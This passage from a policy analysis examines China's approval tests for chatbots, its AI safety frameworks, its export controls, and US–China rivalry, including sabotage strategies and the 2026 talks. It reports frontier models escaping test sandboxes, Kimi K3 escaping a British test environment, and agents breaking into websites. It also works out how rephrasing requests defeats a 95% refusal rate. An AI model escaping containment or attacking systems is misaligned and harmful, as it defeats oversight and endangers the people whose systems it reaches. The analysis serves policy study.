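| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
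| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The test in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all. The model must give acceptable answers to questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, and may not collect data from a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful.

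The CAC relies partly on what companies report, but its specialised teams have also audited services, according to Singer and Sheehan. The teams have paid most attention to how often a model responds appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

The measures set no deadline for a decision. Baidu had been waiting for a licence for its ERNIE chatbot and received it on 31 August 2023, only two weeks after the rules took effect. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. A well-prepared company that has filed before can probably move faster.

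Approvals have become much more common. Singer and Sheehan count 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, for a total of 302. By the end of 2025 the total was 748 services, plus 435 local registrations, according to a ChatGPT answer that the translator David Cowhig reproduced on his blog in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026). This is a weak source, but if it is right, the CAC accepted about 446 services in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024.

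There is no sign in these numbers that the regulator reserves the market for a few favourites. Baidu was among the first companies to win approval, but so were the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax, while Alibaba had to wait until September. The procedure does favour trusted firms, though less obviously, because companies with experienced compliance staff and good contacts at the provincial office can find out why their models failed, while newcomers have to guess.

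### Why a delay would barely slow the laboratory

The 2023 measures cover only public services, so a laboratory needs no filing to train a model, test it or use it internally. The measures contain no specific rule on publishing weights, so it is less clear how they treat a model that people download rather than use through a service.

This matters little for an ordinary product, since a company earns nothing from a chatbot it can't sell, but it matters a great deal for a laboratory whose AI does much of its research. Suppose each model helps build its successor in one month, and approval takes three months.

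| Month | Inside the laboratory | At the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model A is ready and starts work on model B | The company files A |
| 1 | B is ready and starts work on C | Officials test A |
| 2 | C is ready and starts work on D | Officials test A |
| 3 | D is ready and starts work on E | The CAC approves A for release |

If a laboratory produces a new generation of models every month and government approval takes three months, the laboratory is already using model D when the public first sees model A. If approval took six months, the laboratory would have reached G. A longer review therefore widens the gap between what the laboratory has and what outsiders know about, but does not slow the research. One month per generation is an arbitrary figure, and no company is known to work that fast. At today's pace, with perhaps six months between important models, a three-month approval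 would delay public access by half a generation.

Delay would still hurt the laboratory somewhat, because it would lose revenue and learn nothing from users about where the new model fails. But it would not need chips to serve that model to customers, which might leave more computing power for research. Lin Junyang, for example, complained that customers used up most of his team's computing power at Alibaba.

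One set of rules does apply to research. Since December 2023, institutions that do sensitive work on AI have had to submit projects to an ethics committee. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could affect safety or health, also need a review by outside experts. But each institution appoints its own committee, and a company's committee is unlikely to stop the company's most important project.

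The CAC is aware that models can be dangerous before release. The Standard reported that Wang Lihong, a senior official there, warned on 1 September 2026 about frontier models that escape from "sandboxes", the closed environments in which developers test them, and attack real systems. Approval at release would come too late to prevent such an escape.

### What the tests look for

TC260's 2024 requirements list 31 risks. They start with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the political system, and go on to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, has similar priorities. His September 2026 essay named six major risks from AI, with the threat to political and ideological security first and his warning about hacking later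 in the list (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

The pass marks also suit political content better than they would suit dangerous knowledge. A model can answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. A censor may tolerate this because, as Singer and Sheehan point out, a chatbot's mistake reaches one user, while a social media post can spread to millions. But if the answer explains how to make a virus, giving it to one person may be enough to cause harm. If a model refused 95 per cent of such requests and each new wording had an independent chance of success, someone who tried 14 wordings would have about an even chance of getting an answer.

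TC260 set no question bank or pass rate for biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. It covers these dangers in a separate series, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which it has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI could lower the skill needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that it could find and exploit software flaws automatically. It also raised the possibility that a future AI might become self-aware and seek power. The second edition kept the same structure but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The second edition also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle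 was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in the second edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The concern about open-source models is awkward for Beijing because they are an important part of its economic strategy.

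The third edition, of September 2026, goes further than the second, which had treated a leap in intelligence as something for the future. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 wrote that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human prediction and control. The CAC's own centre for data and technology and companies in the industry were among those that helped draft the new text, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). So officials had seen the idea of self-improvement, and were willing to publish it, two months before *Qiushi* printed its article on an intelligence explosion.

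Much of the new material concerns agents. According to OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean column on the framework, a company should give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky operations, and cancel the agent's credentials when it is retired. TC260 also proposed five grades of risk and regulatory sandboxes in which companies could try out systems with some protection from liability. The same document lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk inherent in AI. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, which makes it easy to put rogue agents and American chip bans under the same heading.

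In its opening principles, TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority". A company could cite that phrase to oppose almost any demand to delay a model's release.

### Which of these rules bind

| Measure | Main concerns | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Content, training data | Binding on public services |
| TC260's requirements of 2024 and the national standard of 2025 | Content, training data | Formally voluntary, but officials use them to judge filings |
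| Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Content, weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Not binding |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | AI risks in general | Binding, but with no testing duty for AI developers |
| Policy opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Data poisoning, system flaws, loss of control | Ministry policy; a mandatory standard is in preparation |
| Safety commitments by 16 companies | Frontier risks | Voluntary |

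The rules with the most legal force cover catastrophic risks the least. Legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article that commits the state to support AI research, improve ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring. The article gives ministries a legal basis for later rules but does not require developers to prove anything new.

Agents are the most likely exception. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions in May 2026 telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave the final decision to the user. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the drafters include pass marks for loss of control, as TC260 did for political content,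 China would have a binding test for it, while most governments have only discussed the danger.

Other official work is less ambitious. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities started building a safety benchmark in July 2026 to test large models for problems such as data leaks and invented facts.

The companies made their commitments around the time DeepSeek R1 was released. The commitments closely resemble those that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A few weeks after the R1 release, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. It calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible. However,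 it is a network of existing universities and institutes, and it has no legal right to demand a model from a company.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows a gap in government testing before release. In August 2026, a month after it came out, the model got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other organisations' websites. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also tested models for dangerous abilities, but only as research. No Chinese regulator has announced that it stopped a model because of such abilities.

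### The swing between control and growth

China's leaders may decide whether to make the tests harder based more on how they see the country's position than on the dangers of AI. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle, with four periods since 2017, in which leaders loosen rules when they see China as weak and tighten them when they feel confident.

| Period | Sense of China's technical position | Economy | AI policy |
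|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on internet companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI, national AI law postponed |
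| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek R1 | Weak | Mixed |

The fourth period is hard to predict because confidence and weak growth pull policy in opposite directions. In 2025 officials ordered companies to label AI-generated content, and authorities in Zhejiang reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff. At the same time, the government was urging hospitals and local offices to use DeepSeek's models.

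The two causes are hard to separate with so few periods. Singer and Sheehan say that technical confidence and the economy moved together until 2025, but their figures fit that claim only loosely. Policy was still permissive in the first period, when growth was healthy, and the crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3 per cent. Both facts suggest that leaders' view of the technology matters more than the economy. Singer and Sheehan also mention a simpler explanation for the easing after 2023, which is that the CAC may have learned that it could control what chatbots say.

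If the pattern holds, the forecast depends on the race with the United States.

| | Strong economy | Weak economy |
|---|---|---|
| **China catches up** | Stricter tests and slower approvals | Pressure in both directions, as in 2025 |
| **China falls behind** | Fairly loose rules, as before 2020 | The loosest rules, as in 2023 |

Claude Mythos tested this pattern. Like ChatGPT, it was an American advance that alarmed Beijing, so officials should have loosened the rules. Instead, they moved to tighten control over exports and hacking tools. One explanation is that Chinese models were by then close enough to the frontier for leaders to feel confident. Another is that ChatGPT showed that Chinese companies were missing a market, while Mythos showed that a model could damage a power grid or a bank. A government that feels behind may relax rules on a useful product and still tighten them on a dangerous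 one, a distinction that Singer and Sheehan's two causes don't account for.

### Three futures for a Chinese Mythos

In July 2026, the day after Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference, ChinaTalk published three scenarios for the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos. The scenarios use a hypothetical model, Z.ai's "GLM 6".

**Open release.** Z.ai publishes the model's weights within hours of announcing it. A few days later, security specialists discover that it is as good as Mythos at finding unknown software flaws. Foreign companies rush to adopt it because it is cheap, and Z.ai's value approaches $500 billion. Chinese companies are more exposed to attack than American ones, which used Mythos to repair their systems first. Officials can't recall a file that anyone may already have copied, so they accept the risk and quietly start checking later models for hacking ability as well as political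 content.

**Staged access.** Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang hints in a speech that companies should share breakthrough models with the state before release. Z.ai then proposes a joint project to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Ministries and large state companies such as State Grid, which runs most of the electricity network, get the model first and repair their systems, while the Ministry of State Security searches for flaws it can exploit abroad. Two months after a weakened version is released, provincial governments and trusted firms such as Huawei get the full version. Most Chinese companies wait several more months, by which time rival laboratories have similar models.

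**Secrecy.** The model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours.

Staged access is the scenario closest to the pre-release testing model, and ChinaTalk's reason for expecting delay is persuasive. Officials would be blamed for approving a model that later shut down a power station, but not for asking for another evaluation. In the scenario, testing ends only because the gap with American models keeps widening. The CAC has approved more services each year, which is evidence against delay, but those services were chatbots whose worst likely failure was an embarrassing answer.

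The open scenario suits an industrial policy based on cheap, widely used models. Secrecy would suit a government that was mobilising or saw AI mainly as a weapon. It would also be the hardest of the three scenarios for outsiders to rule out.

### From the July talks to the October rules

A few days before the conference, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had attended meetings with the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which covered open, closed and unreleased models. Officials proposed to treat theft or leaks of AI technology as offences under national security law and to restrict who could invest in AI start-ups, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls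 as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

In Announcement 48, published on 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. They would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17. The proposed bans cover tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson said the government wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

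For large models, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods if the model met any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares them with the models available in October:

- **Training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations.** No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this. The largest used about a fifth as much.
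- **At least 2 trillion parameters.** Four Chinese models qualified, among them Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.
- **A place in the world's top ten.** Any of several measures would count, such as performance, use or safety, and the ministries did not name a ranking. Officials could apply this test to almost any well-known model.

The proposal has large exceptions. It would cover a company that installs such a model on computers abroad, but not foreign customers who use the model through an online programming interface (API), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports could receive licences automatically. It is still uncertain how officials would treat the first publication of a new open model. An automatic licence might be a formality, or it might give the ministry a chance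 to block the release.

One part of the announcement already binds companies. Since 16 October they have had to register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, lists permission to use a model's weights abroad among the transactions companies must register. Registration is meant to show officials what is leaving the country and is not a licence. The requirement came about six months after Mythos and is the first binding Chinese rule that one could plausibly call a response to Mythos.

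The rest was still a proposal at the start of December, more than two weeks after the comment period closed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

Companies acted before the text was final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Z.ai had acted earlier, in August, the month it claimed to have matched Mythos. It reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

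So far, China has a milder version of staged access, which the laboratories run themselves. The public gets weakened or closed models, but there is no public evidence that ministries and state companies get the full ones first. The laboratories may have restricted their models because they anticipated the export rules, wanted to protect their reputations after a summer of AI break-ins, or had received private instructions. Removing hacking material from the training data makes misuse harder, though Xiaojian Li of Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, says no method removes the risk completely.

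The export proposal also gives laboratories a reason to keep their best models closed, since selling access through an API would need no licence. A closed model is easier to monitor and withdraw than one that people have downloaded. But the proposed controls, like the filing rules, apply only when a model leaves the company. A Chinese laboratory could still use an unreleased model to build the next one without either ministry's permission.

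## Responses aimed at the rival: copying, sabotage and negotiation

Under the strategic-rivalry model, a government builds its whole response to advanced AI around a rival country. If it can't win by building better AI, it tries to copy the leader's systems, stop the leader from finishing them, or negotiate an agreement that binds both sides. It acts when it sees the rival pulling ahead, whatever its own laboratories are doing. Because it competes mainly through spies, diplomats and trade officials, it may leave its companies much as they are. It accepts limits on its own developers only if the rival accepts them too.

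How far a state would go depends on what it thinks the leader stands to gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some people expect AI to provide one. In their scenario, an intelligence explosion makes the leader's advantage compound, and nobody can catch up. The leader then develops weapons that could disable a rival's nuclear forces, and can end every other AI programme by threat or attack.

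Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine and contrast it with two other views. Some experts think nobody will be able to control superintelligence, so the first country to build it will lose along with everyone else. Others expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without upsetting the military balance. A government that accepted the dominance doctrine would have the strongest motive for sabotage, while one that feared losing control would have more reason to seek an agreement. A government that expected only economic change would get most of what it wanted by copying.

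### How the options change as the lead grows

| The leader's position | Copying | Sabotage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few months ahead | Cheap and useful | Large risk for a small gain | Possible, since either side could end up behind |
| A year or two ahead | Worth more, but the leader guards its models better | Tempting if the follower fears domination | The follower wants it more and the leader less |
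| AI does most of the leader's research | A copied model soon goes out of date | Most tempting, with little time left | The follower can offer little except restraint |
| Decisive advantage | Too late | Probably too late | The leader sets the terms |

The two sides may disagree on which row they are in. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States led by at least a year, perhaps 18 months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Epoch AI's average estimate was seven months. Trump also gave a reason the leading country might refuse to cooperate: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

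Aschenbrenner thought the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. He thought China would have no better option, and that a deal would avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage (quoted in Amadori et al.). The plan's weakness is its timing, because a government that expects to lose has strong reason to act before the offer arrives, when sabotage might still work.

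### What copying can and can't do

The best-known accusations concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. China responded to the charge but still took part in AI talks with the United States later that month.

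DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in *Nature* in September 2025. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's systems, so the model could have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the American companies hold the account records and the Chinese companies hold the training data. Anthropic had a political as well as a commercial interest in the accusation, because it also cited distillation as a reason for tighter chip controls.

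Spies can steal what a model's answers don't reveal, such as weights, chip designs and unpublished methods. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while working to start a company in China. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but the verdict doesn't establish that Beijing sent him. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, but it did not report that any technology had been stolen.

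China's government routinely denies sponsoring hacking or theft. Its July proposal to punish leaks of AI technology suggests that it now worries about losing China's own secrets. Its leaders would have had less reason to propose this if they thought Chinese companies could only follow others.

Copying can shorten a lag, but the lag grows again if the copier still improves its models more slowly than the leader. Suppose a laboratory that is seven months behind steals the leader's newest model and can run it immediately, which brings the two level. If the thief then improves its models only 60 per cent as fast as the leader, it falls behind by 0.4 months every month and is seven months behind again after about a year and a half. If AI made both laboratories five times faster, the same gap in capability would return in three and a half months.

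Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, achieves less than stealing the model, because the copier sees only the answers of a model that the leader has already released. The leader may be using a better one internally. A copied model also doesn't come with the chips to run it. In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal the leading American system and China still trails. To take the lead, a country has to do something its rival hasn't done, unless the rival stops. But a follower that only wants to avoid being dominated may be able to accept a lag of a few months.

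### Threats and sabotage

China has already used one economic threat that could slow a rival's AI industry. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. Exports for use in the most advanced chips would need case-by-case approval. China suspended the controls after a trade truce. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the suspension now runs to January 2027 and that Washington complains supplies are still short. Beijing can apply this kind of pressure gradually and withdraw it later, which makes it less dangerous than an attack on a data centre. But China announced these controls in response to American trade measures, not an AI breakthrough.

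A state could go further and sabotage its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would disable a rival's project before it produced a system that could dominate them. They reasoned that because each side knows this, neither should make an open bid for dominance. They called this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers.

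The comparison with nuclear weapons is looser than the name suggests. A state deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project is finished, because it may have no chance to punish the rival later. The argument therefore depends on four premises.

First, each side must see the other's bid in time. Hendrycks and his co-authors pointed out that large data centres are hard to hide and that AI companies are easy to spy on. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, replied in AI Frontiers in 2025 that observation is much harder than they suggested. Satellite images can show how many cooling towers a data centre has, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design a successor, and a better algorithm may leave no outward sign. A state could miss a real bid or attack a project that was no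 threat.

Sabotage also requires the rival's project to be vulnerable. Its data centres depend on power, cooling and complicated software, all of which an attacker could damage. But a laboratory can keep copies of its weights elsewhere, spread the work over several sites and restart after an attack. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, yet Iran kept enriching uranium. Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay an AI programme than to end it, and a saboteur may have to attack repeatedly as the target's defences improve.

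The threat of sabotage must also be credible. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of power, water and transport companies and in some cases had kept access for at least five years. China denied it. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged such intrusions at a private meeting, in remarks that the Americans took as a warning about Taiwan. So China may have the means to disrupt an American data centre's power supply. It is much less clear what would make it do so, because progress towards superintelligence has no obvious threshold that would trigger an attack. A leader deciding whether to attack a nuclear-armed country over a training run might prefer to wait for better evidence, and the rival might rely on that delay.

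Finally, both sides have to control escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests a ladder that begins with spying and covert cyberattacks and ends with physical strikes, and recommends building data centres away from cities. The objection is that the victim could mistake an accident for sabotage, or a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

AI can make such mistakes more likely. According to a CNN story retold by Huxiu, American special-forces analysts used a chatbot in spring 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. A senior analyst reread the report and stopped a boarding operation when aircraft were already in the air. The account rests on CNN's four sources, since the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

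The two armed forces do have ways to talk. They held two days of crisis-communication talks in Washington in early November 2026 and met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents has made slow progress because American officials disagree about it. These arrangements deal with ships and aircraft, and a disabled data centre would be a harder case because both governments might be unwilling to admit what had happened.

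No Chinese official is known to have endorsed or rejected mutual sabotage. China's record on arms control suggests that it would dislike the openness involved, because Chinese strategists have long argued that transparency favours the stronger side. But Chen Yixin's warning about American models presented China as the likely victim of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, and if Beijing sees itself that way, it has a reason to prepare a response in kind. Xi and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, both now use the phrase "strategic stability". In nuclear theory it means that neither side gains by striking first, but Xi applies it to relations in general, so his use of it is not evidence that Beijing accepts deterrence through sabotage.

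Wang, who moved to Meta, has since raised a different worry, writing in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, a state might sabotage a rival to prevent an accident that would hurt both, even if the rival had promised not to dominate anyone.

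### When racing, sabotage or agreement makes sense

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how these arguments fit together for the country that is behind.

| Choice | Chance that the rival wins | Chance of a shared accident | Chance of dangerous escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Sabotage | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Agreement | 60% | 5% | 0% |

The remaining chance in each row is an outcome the country can live with, which costs nothing. The rival's chance is highest under an agreement because it might cheat. The expected cost of each choice is the sum of each chance multiplied by the cost of that outcome:

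expected cost = (chance the rival wins × cost of losing) + (chance of an accident × its cost) + (chance of escalation × its cost)

If losing costs 100, the best choice depends on the other two costs.

| Cost of an accident | Cost of escalation | Race | Sabotage | Agreement | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 58 | 94 | 62 | Race |
| 40 | 50 | 58 | 49 | 62 | Sabotage |
| 200 | 200 | 90 | 110 | 70 | Agreement |

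A government races if it fears losing to its rival much more than it fears an accident. It turns to sabotage if it thinks it can keep the resulting conflict small. It prefers an agreement to a race if an accident would do more than two thirds as much harm as losing. Better inspection can also make an agreement preferable. In the first row, if inspection cut the chance that the rival cheats and wins from 60 to 45 per cent, the expected harm from an agreement would fall to 47, which is lower than the expected harm from racing.

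*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in no country's interest, even the likely winner's. It defines racing as making decisions about frontier AI mainly in order to reach AGI before others. The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or likely to race.

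Their first objection implies that an accident would do more harm. They list five dangers: AI systems that seize power, people who use AI to seize it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that breaks society, and a gradual transfer of control to machines. These rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one doesn't rule out the others. Their second objection is that losing would be less harmful, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everybody else. Both changes favour agreement in the calculation above.

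The danger of preventive war also changes the first table, because racing could itself provoke an attack. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the loss from racing in the first row of the results rises from 58 to 78, and an agreement becomes the best choice. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the same effect when they say that the threat of sabotage can deter a race.

The third objection concerns what the rival will do. People who favour racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with scores. If neither country races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

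Now suppose that each country that races lowers both countries' scores by 1.5 to account for accidents. A country that races alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If both race, each gets −1, but a country that holds back while the other races gets −1.5. Each country's best choice is therefore to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it gives both sides a reason to build trust. If the reduction were below 1, racing would always be the better choice, and if it were above 2, holding back would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose their scores only to rank the outcomes, so the change in the type of game is meaningful but the exact thresholds are not.

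They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent certain to race, but in 2025 they did not think a race had begun. That view is harder to defend from Beijing's side after Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But China also has fewer chips, so racing might do little to reduce its rival's chance of winning. If it reduced that chance only from 60 to 58 per cent, the loss in the first row would be 66 from racing and 62 from an agreement. A country that can do little to change the result of a race has less reason to join it, though for the same reason it may find sabotage more attractive.

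### What war games add

Some researchers have tried to study how such choices would play out by having people act as governments. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years, in which teams played AI companies and states, including China. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and security against theft made a large difference. The paper reports recurring themes from the facilitators' experience, so it doesn't show how often a China team chose to steal, attack or negotiate. AI 2027 is a single finished scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but no records of the individual games were published.

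These war-game results are weak evidence of how Beijing would act. The person playing China is rarely a Chinese official and has often read the same American forecasts as the other players. A few players decide for the whole country, which assumes that a state acts as a single person. The rules also shape the results. If the designers assume that the first team to reach superintelligence wins, the China team has to steal or attack, and running another 40 sessions would only repeat that assumption. War games are better at exposing problems that players had not considered, such as how to verify that the other side is keeping an agreement.

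### China's offers to the rest of the world

China has pursued agreement mainly through proposals open to every country. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. In a 13-point plan for global AI governance published at the same time, the government promised to help poorer countries gain access to AI and called for common rules.

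In November 2026 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, according to El Balad's *الصين: على البشرية استخدام التقنيات الناشئة وإدارتها بطريقة مسؤولة* (2026). He also warned against technology barriers and defining national security too broadly. China is also active in technical bodies. Its market regulator claims to have led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them general and 49 for particular uses such as smart cities, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*.

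These efforts may win China friends and customers, but they do little to restrain the United States, because a global body can't bind a country that rejects it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Beijing has been much less friendly to proposals from the country in the lead. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". From a follower's position, a slowdown combined with limits on chips would hold everyone back while keeping the Americans in front. The hostile reaction is therefore weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a slowdown on equal terms. People's Daily had published Zeng Yi's argument for slowing down slightly, which had no American advantage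 attached. Trump had the opposite suspicion and complained that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead of China.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. Huxiu reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the agenda. Leaving them out made the talks easier to hold but removed the subject on which China most wants concessions.

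Xi visited Washington a few days later. Both governments then announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by the end of November. They also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither defined an incident. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls the subject of the dialogue AI, while the White House calls it "super intelligence" and says that both leaders agreed to use the term.

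Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

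The United States doesn't yet have the first of these pieces. According to *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* (2026), an opinion article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, no federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. Without such a requirement, officials may learn about an escaped agent only from the news, which would make a hotline of little use.

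China wanted the November round to settle more of the details. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, listed three aims for the two sides: define what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. The first two overlap with American aims, but Kratsios's objection applies to the third. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri similarly argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

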